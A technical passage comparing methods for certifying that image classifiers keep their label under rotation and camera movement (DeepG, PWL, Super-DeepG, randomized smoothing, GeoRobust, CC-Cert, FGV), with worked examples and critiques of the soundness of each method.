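The residual, which is the pixel's value minus the line, is never negative at the sampled angles but is negative at some other angles. At 0° the line is at 1.07, above the maximum pixel value of 1. At 45° the line is at 0.36, above the pixel's value of 0.30.

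The second step finds a Lipschitz constant for the residual. The pixel's constant plus the steepness of the line is enough, because the residual can't change faster than the two combined. This pixel is about 2.55 pixels from the centre, so its value changes by at most √2 · 2.55 ≈ 3.6 per radian, even where black meets white. Adding 0.9 for the line gives 4.5. DeepG instead gets its constants by evaluating the derivative with a range of angles as the input, which gives a range that contains every possible slope.

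The third step bounds how far the line rises above the pixel's value and lowers the line by that bound. The verifier divides the sub-interval, of width w, into N equal pieces and measures the residual at the midpoint of each. Between measurements, the residual can fall below the smallest measured value by at most the usual slack, Lw/(2N).

With L = 4.5 and w = 0.785 radians, 89 pieces bring the slack below 0.02. DeepG needs fewer measurements because it uses the DOO splitting rule. With a tolerance of 0.02, it finds that the line is up to 0.08 too high. Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle. The same three steps, with the directions reversed, give the upper line.

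The final line is sound no matter how badly the first step chose it, because the third step covers every angle. A poor fit or a large tolerance only widens the enclosure. Balunović and colleagues measured the effect of the tolerance for rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%. With 100 samples, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of certified images from 54.8% to 96.5% and took a tenth of a second longer. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 raised the share only to 98.2% and increased the time from 1.2 to 46.1 seconds.

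DeepG bounds the entire path from angle to pixel value as a single function. If each operation is bounded separately, such as every multiplication in the interpolation formula, the errors accumulate. For scaling by up to 4%, Balunović and colleagues certified 75% of images with DeepG and 23% with a version that uses linear bounds on each operation.

This method also doesn't need the black mask that *TSS* applies to the corners. In the interpolation formula from the first section, the weight of an edge pixel falls to zero over a distance of one pixel outside the frame. When a source point leaves the image, the pixel's value therefore fades to black instead of jumping, so it still has a Lipschitz constant.

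On large networks, computing the lines takes less time than running the verifier. Balunović and colleagues tested a network with 312,000 neurons on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 2° in either direction. Computing the lines took an average of 25 seconds per image, and the verifier took another 528 seconds. The verifier certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images using the lines, compared with 1.3% using fixed limits.

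### PWL: several lines per pixel

One lower and one upper line fit a strongly curved pixel function badly. For the five samples above, the best single upper line is 1.02 − 0.25φ. At φ = 0.7 it gives 0.85, almost twice the pixel's value of 0.44. A second upper line, 1.67 − 1.75φ, also lies above all the samples. Taking the lower of the two upper lines at each angle reduces the bound at φ = 0.7 to 0.45.

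*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a method called PWL. PWL divides the sub-interval into parts and fits one line to the samples in each part. Every line must stay above (or below) the samples in all the parts. A Lipschitz bound then determines how far to shift the lines, as in DeepG. The upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines, and the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines.

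Extra lines can tighten the bounds only so far, because the enclosure must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The example pixel's curve bulges upwards, so extra lines tighten its upper bound but not its lower one, where a single straight line is the best convex choice. Batten and colleagues note that two segments work best for a curve with a single sharp corner and help less when the curve rises and falls many times.

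PWL also uses a stronger verifier, VENUS, which turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so VENUS doesn't have to replace the bend in the function with loose linear bounds. But in the worst case, the number of on-off combinations the solver has to try doubles with every unit.

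Batten and colleagues first compared single-line bounds with two-segment bounds on 50 MNIST images, without splitting the range of angles. For a small convolutional network and rotations of up to 10°, adding the second segment raised the share of certified images from 20% to 48%. It also cut the average time from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because tighter bounds let the solver finish sooner.

In their tests on a two-layer network with rotations of up to 5°, VENUS certified 26% of the images using single lines and found counterexamples for the other 74%. With two segments, it certified 28% and found counterexamples for 72%. At least one image therefore had a counterexample with single lines but was certified with two segments. That counterexample can't have been a rotated version of the image, so it must have been one of the extra images in the looser enclosure. A counterexample from a verifier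 of this kind shows that the classifier fails under rotation only if some angle produces that image.

On DeepG's own MNIST test, with rotations of up to 30° either way, PWL certified 92.9% of the 98 correctly classified images, compared with 87.8% for DeepG. VENUS, a stronger verifier, certified 90.8% with single lines, so it accounts for three of the five additional images and the second segment for the other two.

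Batten and colleagues argue that adding segments is better than shortening the sub-intervals, because each extra sub-interval requires another run of the verifier, while an extra segment only requires solving a small linear program. This is true for a slow verifier such as VENUS, but may not be for a fast one that runs on a graphics processor.

### Super-DeepG: everything in one pass

Super-DeepG (Cohen et al., April 2026) computes the same kind of lines as DeepG but replaces DeepG's two slow parts, the linear program and the repeated splitting, with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

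The formula for the fit relies on the best lower line always touching at least one sample. If it touched none, moving it up would bring it closer to all of them. So Super-DeepG finds the best lower line through each sample and keeps the best of these lines. For a given sample, the samples to its right set an upper limit on the slope, and those to its left set a lower limit. Between these limits, the average distance from the line to the samples changes linearly with the slope, so the best slope is one of the two limits. It is the lower limit if the given sample is to the right of the average angle, and the upper limit if it is to the left.

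In the DeepG example, the lines from the sample at 0.7 to the other four have slopes of −0.90, −1.06, −1.60 and −1.75. A lower line through the sample at 0.7 must have a slope of at least −0.90 to stay on or below the other samples, and a slope of exactly −0.90 gives DeepG's line, 1.07 − 0.90φ. The sample at 0.1 gives the same line. No valid lower line passes through any of the three middle samples, because they all lie above the line joining the outer two.

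The formula printed in the paper swaps the two cases by mistake. For the sample at 0.7, it uses the limit set by samples further right, but there are none. The program is probably correct, since Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every comparison. Even a badly chosen line would be sound after the shift.

For the shift, Super-DeepG uses a uniform grid of N pieces in each sub-interval. To match DeepG's tolerance ε, the slack Lw/(2N) must be at most ε, so

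N ≥ Lw/(2ε).

For MNIST, Cohen and colleagues use L = 29 per radian. With a sub-interval of 1° and a tolerance of 0.001, the rule gives 254 pieces. They list 247, apparently because they round 1° to 0.017 radians. Using fewer pieces makes the enclosure wider, but it remains sound because the shift depends on the number of pieces actually used.

An error in L would be more serious. Durand and colleagues report in an erratum dated 23 April 2026 that they added a missing term, the slope of the line, to the Lipschitz constant in the PWL code. Cohen and colleagues take their constants from that code and don't mention the correction. If the term is missing there too, the correct L is at most twice the value used, because a fitted line passes through two samples and so is never steeper than the pixel's own Lipschitz constant. With the MNIST settings above, the lines would be misplaced by at most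 about 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Even with an error that small, the lines can't be used to prove anything about every angle.

Cohen and colleagues compared the tools on the first 100 test images of each dataset. These are the results for MNIST, with rotations of up to 30° either way and a clean accuracy of 98%:

| Tool | Sub-interval | Certified accuracy | Time per image | Hardware |
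|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.38 s | processor |
| PWL (published result) | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s | processor |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 s | graphics card |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 s | processor |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s | graphics card |

With sub-intervals of 1°, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certify every image that the network labels correctly, and Super-DeepG is 526 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10° in either direction and the same sub-intervals, both reach a certified accuracy of 65%, compared with a clean accuracy of 74%. DeepG takes 2,389.70 seconds per image and Super-DeepG takes 7.58. Using 10 samples per line instead of 1,000 reduces Super-DeepG's time to 1.90 seconds, and it still certifies all the same images.

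The speed-up comes from both new formulas and different hardware, and Cohen and colleagues don't separate the two effects. DeepG can't use a graphics card, and they note that it ran more slowly on their processor than its developers had reported. The networks also matter, because the DeepG project had trained them on transformed images and on images with adversarial pixel noise to make them easier to certify.

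The comparison with PWL is less direct. Cohen and colleagues couldn't run PWL because it depends on a mixed-integer solver, so they used its published result. Batten and colleagues describe that test as ten sub-problems of 3°, but those would cover only half of the 60° range, while ten of 6° would cover all of it. At 6°, PWL certifies five more images than Super-DeepG, so the extra segments and the exact treatment of ReLU help. Super-DeepG overtakes PWL only by using shorter sub-intervals. There is no result for PWL at 1°. It might also reach 98% there, but it would have to run its slow verifier 60 times per image.

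### Why shorter sub-intervals help more than a finer grid

Cohen and colleagues also varied the sub-interval length and the inner grid separately on MNIST. Shortening the sub-intervals raised certified accuracy until it reached clean accuracy. Increasing N from 250 to 25,000 made little difference but took longer.

This is because N affects only the slack. At 6° and N = 14,500, the slack is about 0.0001, far less than one brightness step, so increasing N further would gain almost nothing. The rest of the gap between the two lines exists because the pixel's curve bends and a straight line can't follow it. If the curve's second derivative is at most C, a line through its two ends misses it by at most Cw²/8, so making the sub-interval six times shorter reduces this bound by a factor of 36. The curve can also have a corner where the source point crosses from one cell to the next. If the slope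 changes by J there, the error is at most Jw/4, which shrinks by a factor of six.

Narrower pixel bounds also leave fewer ReLU units whose input could be either positive or negative, and only those units add error in CROWN.

Shorter sub-intervals can even reduce the total computation. With 1° sub-intervals and N = 250, Super-DeepG evaluates about 15,000 angles over the 60 degrees. With 6° sub-intervals and N = 14,500, it evaluates 145,000 and certifies 12 fewer images. The shorter sub-intervals require 60 runs of the CROWN verifier instead of ten, but each run is quick.

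### From turning the image to moving the camera

Turning an image in its own plane corresponds to only one camera movement, a roll about the viewing direction. A camera can also pitch up or down, or yaw left or right. In May 2026, Durand and colleagues extended PWL to these movements and to shifts in the camera's position. The mapping between the views before and after the movement is a homography, a transformation that keeps straight lines straight but can change angles and proportions. This mapping is valid for any scene if the camera only turns, but it requires a flat scene, such as a road sign or runway, if the camera changes position.

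Pixel values still come from bilinear interpolation, but the source point moves differently. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels, and let a pixel lie s pixels to the right of the image centre. After a yaw of ψ, its source point is at a horizontal distance from the centre of

f · (f sin ψ + s cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − s sin ψ).

Rotation in the image plane involves no such division. Here, the denominator is zero when tan ψ = f/s. At this critical angle, the pixel's line of sight runs parallel to the original image plane, so no point in the original image corresponds to it. As ψ approaches the critical angle, the source point moves away without limit, and so does its speed:

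f(f² + s²) / (f cos ψ − s sin ψ)².

In an image-plane rotation, a source point moves at the same speed at every angle, but in a yaw its speed depends on the angle. With f = 100 and s = 30, the speed is 109 pixels per radian at 0°, 116 at 5° and about 30,000 at 70°. It grows without bound near the critical angle of 73.3°, so the Lipschitz argument fails for any range that includes this angle. Durand and colleagues tested yaws of at most 20°, below the critical angles of 72° to 90° that they found in their experiments. In a range that stops short of the critical angle, the speed is highest at one of the two ends, so a valid constant is easy to compute.

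Their tool fits two segments to both the upper and the lower bound. It also halves the range from the first step and processes the pixels in parallel. For ordinary rotations of 5°, it computed the bounds in 7.0 seconds for an MNIST image and 98.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 87.6 and 910.3 seconds for PWL.

Durand and colleagues then passed the bounds to VENUS and tested standard competition networks on 100 images from each of three datasets. GTSRB consists of photographs of traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of images certified:

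| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll gives much better results than pitch or yaw on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Durand and colleagues point out that roll is the same as rotating the image, which training often includes. On GTSRB, no image got a certificate for any movement, but 178 of the verifier's runs timed out, so some of these results are not proven failures.

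The enclosure may account for part of the weakness. The certified share of MNIST images falls from 76% for a yaw range of 1° to 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. Durand and colleagues used a single enclosure for the whole range, and larger movements make the pixel curves harder to enclose. They call splitting the range the usual remedy, and Super-DeepG's gain from shorter sub-intervals suggests it would help here too.

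Padding also affects the certified share. For yaws of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, filling the missing areas with a mirror image instead of black raised the share from 34% to 42%. At 5°, the share rose only from 7% to 9%.

Durand and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether a runway is visible in an image, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. They reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels to keep verification feasible and did not train the network for robustness. The verifier certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°.

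## What exactly is guaranteed, and what can void it?

DeepG, PWL and Super-DeepG give deterministic certificates. If their Lipschitz constants and arithmetic are correct, the label is the same at every angle. An unlucky sample of noisy copies can make a smoothed classifier's certificate false, but the method limits the probability of this, for example to 0.1%. Some other tools estimate a Lipschitz constant from observed outputs, and they limit neither the error in that estimate nor how often it makes a certificate false. Cohen and colleagues reject both smoothing and unsound methods because they want deterministic and sound guarantees for runway detection.

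### Why hundreds of tests need no correction

Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error per image, but a certificate with 556 grid angles depends on 556 statistical tests. If each test had a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 43%. The chance of a false certificate would still be at most 0.1%.

If the certificate would be false for an image, the smoothed classifier changes its label somewhere in the range. At least one grid angle must then have a true radius no larger than the tolerance T, because if every radius were larger, the balls would cover the whole range and the label could not change. The image and the classifier determine which grid angles have such a small radius, so we can choose one of them before the program draws any noise.

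The program issues a certificate only if every angle passes, so a false certificate requires a bad angle to pass its own test, which happens with a probability of at most 0.1%. The other 555 tests can only block the certificate, so they can't make a false one more likely. A correction for multiple tests is necessary when one lucky result is enough, as when someone tests 556 drugs and announces any that seems to work.

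The pseudocode of Li and colleagues nevertheless divides the 0.1% by the number of angles, which nearly doubles the number of copies needed at an angle where the base model labels every copy correctly.

On average, at most 0.5 certificates are false among 500 test images, which changes certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the chance that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 39%, so claiming that all of them hold at once would require a stricter confidence level for each image.

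### Looking at the votes more than once

Progressive sampling tests each angle again after every batch of noisy copies, so an angle that should fail gets many chances to pass. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that an ordinary confidence interval guarantees its stated error rate only when the data are tested once.

The pseudocode in Appendix J of *TSS* does not correct for these repeated looks. On CIFAR-10, batches of 256 copies and a limit of 10,000 allow up to 40 looks per angle. Each look has an error probability of 0.1%/556, so the probability that the bad angle passes in any of the 40 is at most 40/556 × 0.1%, or about 0.007%. The procedure divides by the number of angles, which is unnecessary, but this more than makes up for not dividing by the number of looks. The stated confidence of 99.9% therefore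 holds on any grid with at least as many angles as looks.

Anyone who removes the division by 556 to save time has to correct for the 40 looks instead, by dividing the 0.1% by 40. Without any correction, the same argument would only limit the error to 4%. The correction restores the guarantee and still saves about a fifth of the copies at easy angles.

Another solution is to check the results less often. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) samples in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, so it has to account for only four checks. The 2024 paper instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every copy. All of these intervals hold simultaneously with the stated probability, so the program can stop at any point.

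### The classifier in use also votes on a sample

A smoothing certificate applies to the label with the highest probability over the full noise distribution. A deployed classifier can only count votes on a finite number of noise samples, so it may return another label even when the certificate is true.

The risk of a wrong vote is greatest where the certificate is only just valid. Suppose the noise level σ is 0.25, the interpolation error is 0.1 and the correct label has a probability of 0.67 at a grid angle. By the worst-case formula for smoothing, its probability at a rotated image between grid angles could be as low as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.67) − 0.4) ≈ 0.516. If all the other votes go to a single label, a vote with 1,000 noisy copies then gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. More copies or a larger gap between the radius and the tolerance would reduce this risk.

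### Lipschitz constants estimated from samples

Searching over the rotation angle requires a Lipschitz constant for the margin, but not noise or access to the network's internals. Valid constants are hard to compute for large networks, so some tools estimate one.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, present a tool called DeepGO. It builds the same sawtooth lower bound as the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm. They prove that the bound is sound and converges to the true minimum if the constant K is larger than the smallest valid one. For speed, they then replace K with

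K = η · (largest slope between neighbouring measurements), with η > 1.

Ruan and colleagues justify this by arguing that the largest measured slope approaches the true maximum slope as the number of measurements grows. This argument applies only in the limit, but the search stops after finitely many steps. It also requires the measurements to eventually fill the whole range, but the algorithm saves time by not searching further in regions where its bound is already high.

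A narrow dip shows what can go wrong. Let the margin over the range 0° to 10° be 0.5 + 0.05θ, except between 6.4° and 6.6°, where it plunges in a V shape to −0.2. Run the search with η = 2 and a tolerance of 0.05:

1. It measures 0.5 at 0° and 1.0 at 10°. The slope is 0.05 per degree, so K is 0.1.
2. The lowest point of the sawtooth is at 2.5°, where the margin is 0.625. The slopes are still 0.05, so K doesn't change.
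3. The next two measurements, at 0.625° and 4.375°, also lie on the straight line.
4. The lowest measured margin is now 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.484. The difference is below the tolerance, so the search stops.

The tool would report a minimum margin of at least 0.484 after five measurements, although the classifier gives the wrong label at 6.5°. The true Lipschitz constant is about 10.3 per degree, 206 times the largest slope found in the search. No fixed η protects against every such dip, because a narrower dip of the same depth is steeper.

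In their own experiments with DeepGO, Ruan and colleagues changed individual pixels rather than rotating images. They shrank handwritten digits to 14 × 14 pixels and let eight chosen pixels take any value. For one image of a zero, they report that the network's confidence in the right label never falls below 74.36%. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the same formula for the estimated constant, in a section on provable guarantees.

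Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, apply the idea to rotation, shifts and scaling with a tool called GeoRobust. They note that DeepGO needs an estimate of the Lipschitz constant beforehand, which is hard to get. GeoRobust builds on DIRECT, a search method that doesn't need one. It divides the range into thirds, measures the margin at the centre of each piece, and keeps dividing the pieces that could contain the minimum for some value of the constant.

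GeoRobust's Theorem 1 limits the gap between the lowest margin found and the true minimum. For a single angle, with the range scaled to length 1, the gap after T rounds is less than K/(T + 1), where K is the true Lipschitz constant. So if the network is Lipschitz, the search is guaranteed to find the minimum eventually. But GeoRobust never computes K, so the theorem gives no numerical bound on the gap when the search stops.

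GeoRobust computes a lower bound by taking the lowest margin found and subtracting the largest slope seen so far times half the width of the piece where that margin was found. It labels the image "verified" if the bound is positive. Wang and colleagues state that this bound is valid as long as the search has found the piece that contains the true minimum. The bound also requires the margin inside that piece to be no steeper than the slopes already seen. Neither condition can be checked from the measurements, and the formula leaves out all the other pieces, where the margin could be lower.

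GeoRobust verifies 74.8% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within ±10° and 66.4% within ±30°, taking 0.72 seconds per image on average. A plain grid search with 2,000 queries gives exactly the same percentages. Wang and colleagues treat the grid search as the ground truth, but it also tests only finitely many angles. The agreement is unsurprising because GeoRobust used 244 queries on average and its smallest pieces are 1/243 of the range, so in one dimension it had measured nearly a whole uniform grid. At ±30° these pieces are about 0.25° wide and the 0.2° dip from the example could lie between two measurements, so the percentages are closer to empirical accuracy than to certified accuracy.

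The same weakness appears when a method estimates a quantity other than a slope. According to Li and colleagues, DistSPT, an earlier smoothing method, samples the interpolation error on ImageNet instead of bounding it, so its result there covers only a certain random attack.

### When the angle is random

Another approach is to guarantee only that the label rarely changes when the angle is random. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that the label changes under a chosen distribution of angles. The method works on any classifier that outputs a probability for each label.

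Let d be half the difference between the two highest probabilities for the unrotated image, and let Z be the largest change in any label's probability after a random rotation. If Z is below d, the label can't change. The Chernoff–Cramér inequality then gives, for every t > 0,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td).

The program estimates the average on the right from 200 random rotations and picks the t with the lowest result. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 for safety.

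Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the probability that a sample average is too low. It assumes that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. Under this assumption and with these settings, the chance that all 30 averages are too low is at most (1/3)³⁰, which is negligible. But the theorem also assumes that t is fixed in advance, whereas the program chooses it based on the sample.

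The assumption does not hold when failures are rare and severe. Suppose the label changes only in a strip 0.002° wide within a range of 20°. A random angle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the strip, so there is a 55% chance that all 6,000 rotations miss it. If Z is well below d at every sampled angle, a large t makes the estimated bound almost zero. The program would then certify a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ when the real one is 10⁻⁴. For large t, the standard deviation in this example is about 100 times the mean. With that ratio, the theorem still holds but allows an error probability of up to 99.4%, which is too high to be useful.

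Pautov and colleagues compare their bound with counting failures directly, which needs at least 10,000 rotations to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. CC-Cert needs fewer because it also uses the size of the changes, but it relies on the assumption about their spread. The table shows their results for rotation on 500 images. The last three columns give the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose bound is below the stated failure probability.

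| Images and angles | Training | Correct at 20 tested angles | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | ordinary | 73.4% | 64.6% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | as for smoothing | 72.4% | 57.4% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, ±50° | ordinary | 18.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, ±50° | as for smoothing | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.6% |

For scaling combined with brightness changes on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classifies 10.2% of images correctly at every tested setting, but 10.4% get a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. If both figures come from the same set of images, at least one image got the bound even though the network misclassified it at a tested setting.

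Pautov and colleagues explicitly don't consider the worst case. Their kind of guarantee suits a camera that shakes at random better than one mounted at a slight tilt, because the tilted camera stays at the same angle for every picture. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), for example, still uses the method.

### When the actual rotation differs from the certified one

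Even a deterministic certificate covers only the images that its own rotation formula produces. It doesn't apply to a slightly different image unless it includes an allowance for the difference.

For a smoothed classifier, the allowance is the extra l2 distance ρ that Li and colleagues add to the interpolation error. It must be at least the distance between the image the classifier receives and the nearest certified rotated image. They tested ρ = 0.05 together with rotation and brightness changes. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 70.2% to 64.2% at ±10° and from 61.4% to 55.2% at ±30°. On ImageNet, where the noise level is higher, it fell only from 26.8% to 26.6%.

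The easiest difference to calculate is rounding to the 256 levels (8 bits) of an ordinary image file, which changes a value by at most 1/510. Rounding n values moves the image by an l2 distance of at most √n/510. A CIFAR-10 image has 2,220 values inside the black mask, so the maximum is 0.092. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, the typical distance is 0.053, so the tested allowance of 0.05 is slightly too small even for typical rounding. For ImageNet, the maximum is about 0.67.

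An allowance of 0.092 is hard to accommodate at the lowest noise level, σ = 0.05. Adding it to an interpolation error of 0.05 raises the tolerance to 0.142, just below the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify. Certification would require proving that the correct label has a probability of about 0.998 at every grid angle.

A network verifier can account for rounding with less slack by moving the two lines that bound each pixel's value outwards by 1/510. This allowance per pixel doesn't grow with the size of the image, whereas the l2 allowance grows with the square root of the number of values.

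Most other differences are too large for such an allowance. The table gives rough sizes for a 32 × 32 image, with the last two rows counting a single colour channel:

| Difference | l2 distance | Does ρ = 0.05 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other padding, with the mask in place | 0 | yes |
| Rotation computed in single precision | below 0.001 | yes |
| Rounding to 8 bits | up to 0.092 | no |
| Fresh camera noise, standard deviation 0.01 per value | about 0.47 | no |
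| One white pixel turned by 45° twice instead of 90° once | at least 0.62 | no |
| Nearest-pixel instead of bilinear values, 50 pixels on a sharp edge | about 2 | no |

Padding does not affect the guarantee as long as the classifier applies the black mask from *TSS*, but deploying the classifier without the mask voids the certificate.

A different interpolation rule needs its own certificate. Bicubic interpolation, which uses 16 neighbouring pixels, changes smoothly with the angle, so the same method works with a new Lipschitz constant. Nearest-pixel rounding has no such constant, but it produces only finitely many images, and VeriVis can test them all.

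A certificate for the original image doesn't cover an image that has been rotated twice, because the second rotation interpolates again. A certificate computed from the rotated image doesn't necessarily cover the original either, since rotating it back doesn't restore the lost detail. Li and colleagues point out that another method, IndivSPT, therefore has a different goal. It starts from the transformed image and certifies that the original has the same label.

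### Rounding errors in the proof itself

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a search for images that violate a verifier's result because of this difference. It concludes that verifiers which ignore floating-point error give no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. An l2 allowance doesn't cover this error, because the error arises during the network's own calculations, after the image has entered.

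*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also presents attacks of this kind and proposes interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper bounds that account for rounding error. The paper demonstrates it for linear models and exact certification methods, and leaves other verifiers to future work.

The smoothing theorem allows any base model, however imprecise its arithmetic, but it assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian. When a computer adds noise to a pixel, it rounds the sum, and the rounding depends on the pixel's value. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) warns that a dishonest company could exploit these rounding errors to produce fake certificates for a known test set. It offers a sound procedure that adds almost no overhead for inputs with a fixed set of values, such as 8-bit images. Bilinear interpolation produces values outside that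 set, so a rotation certificate would have to round the grid images first and add the rounding distance to its tolerance.

### A camera that really turns

When a camera turns, it takes a new picture instead of interpolating the old one. Bilinear interpolation can blur fine detail that a camera would still record. In the grey checkerboard that alternates between 0.5 and 0.7, a pixel whose source point lies at the centre of four neighbouring pixels gets their average, 0.6, so the pattern disappears there. A difference of 0.1 at all 740 unmasked pixels would be an l2 distance of 2.7. The new picture also has new noise, and the whole scene shifts if the camera doesn't turn exactly about the centre of the image.

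Li and colleagues combine rotation with brightness changes and pixel noise, and describe this as a model of an attacker who doesn't perform the rotation precisely. The model covers small deviations, but typically not the difference between a computed rotation and a second photograph. A certificate for a physical camera would need a model of how the camera forms its image, with proven limits on that model's error. Without one, a rotation certificate can support a claim about a real camera, but the rest of the evidence has to come from tests with real photographs.

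## Where are these certificates tight, and where are they loose, beside other methods?

When a sound method fails to certify an image, either the classifier misclassifies it at some angle or the bound is too loose to show that it doesn't. Methods differ in whether they lose precision in the pixel bounds, the bounds inside the network, or the noise that a smoothed classifier has to tolerate.

### Intervals in every layer

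Interval propagation is the cheapest way to bound a network. It records only a lowest and a highest possible value for every pixel and every unit. At a linear layer with matrix W and bias b, a program takes the midpoint z and the half-width e of each input interval and computes

new midpoint = Wz + b

new half-width = |W|e,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. At a ReLU unit, it replaces any negative end of the interval with zero. The whole calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network.

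Interval propagation is fast because it ignores how units depend on one another, but this also makes its bounds loose. Suppose two pixels p and q both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes p + q, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another computes p − q, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer adds these two units, the result is 2p, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval propagation gives 0.6 to 1.4, because it treats both units as able to reach their upper limits, or their lower limits, at the same time. The excess width can grow with each further layer.

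Semantify-NN, a tool that Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, adds layers that perform the rotation in front of the classifier, so a verifier designed for pixel noise can handle the combined network. Cohen and colleagues say Semantify-NN is loose because it bounds each sine, cosine, maximum and absolute value in the rotation formula separately, which DeepG avoids.

Bounding each interpolation weight separately can give a loose range even where the image is evenly grey. Suppose a source point moves along a row between two pixels that both have the value 0.8, from 0.4 of the way across to halfway. One pixel's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the other's rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The weights always add up to 1, so the interpolated value stays at 0.8. Separate intervals allow both weights to be at their lowest or highest together, which gives a range from 0.72 to 0.88.

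### Very many tiny sub-intervals

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, accept loose intervals and make up for them with speed. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) cuts the range of angles into very short sub-intervals, bounds each pixel's value with an interval and propagates these intervals through the network. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the image's content, so FGV computes them once for a whole batch. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the rest.

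For MNIST digits and rotations of up to 30° either way, FGV uses sub-intervals of 0.25°, or 240 per image. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10° either way, Cohen and colleagues list sub-intervals of 0.0002°, or 100,000 per image. Even so, Yang and colleagues report a time of less than half a second per CIFAR-10 image.

The grey-area effect explains why the sub-intervals have to be so short. For small movements, a pixel's interval is about as wide as twice its brightness times the distance its source point moves, measured as horizontal plus vertical movement. In a 32 × 32 image, this distance averages 16 pixels per radian. With an average brightness of about 0.47, the predicted width for a sub-interval of 0.0002° is 0.000053, and Yang and colleagues report 0.000054. The width depends on brightness, although only contrast makes a pixel change. If a CIFAR-10 image moves by an l2 distance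 of about 1.65 per degree, as the grid experiments suggested, a typical pixel value changes by only about 0.000007 over the same sub-interval, so the intervals are roughly eight times too wide.

Yang and colleagues also train networks to suit the verifier, a method they call Certified Geometric Training (CGT). For each batch of training images, the program picks a random angle θ and a small interval θ ± ν around it. It then minimises

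κ · loss(scores at θ) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores over θ ± ν).

The worst-case scores combine the lower bound for the correct label with the upper bounds for all other labels. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the network first learns to classify and then to keep its intervals narrow.

This combination certified 94.2% of the 10,000 MNIST test images at ±30°, with a clean accuracy of 99.1%. On CIFAR-10 at ±10°, it certified 63.2%, with a clean accuracy of 80.5%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Yang and colleagues' larger network reached a clean accuracy of 32.2% and a certified accuracy of 17.4% at ±5°.

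The effect of training is clearest in a driving experiment, where a network predicts a steering angle from a road image. For rotations of up to 2°, an ordinary network had an average error of 6.07°, but its certified outputs spanned 180°, the whole range of possible answers. A network trained with CGT had an average error of 5.36° and a certified range 5.43° wide. The verifier and the rotation were the same for both networks.

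### Random noise on the angle

Smoothing over the angle fails for images because rotating twice is not the same as rotating once by the total angle. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) fix this with a second layer of smoothing in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. Let E be an upper bound on the l2 distance between the twice-rotated and once-rotated images. If the inner classifier's label stays the same within distance E of one of these images, it gives both the same label. An outer classifier can then vote over random angles, and the usual radius formula gives a certified range in degrees, with σ now the standard deviation of the random angle.

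The inner classifier gets its robustness from smoothing with pixel noise, so classifying the image at each sampled angle requires a separate set of noisy copies. For CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues use 50 random angles with 15,000 copies each, or 750,000 runs of the base model per image. In one of their tests, using 200 angles instead of 50 raised certified accuracy at 30° from 19% to 25%, but it also increased the time per image from 90 to 351 seconds.

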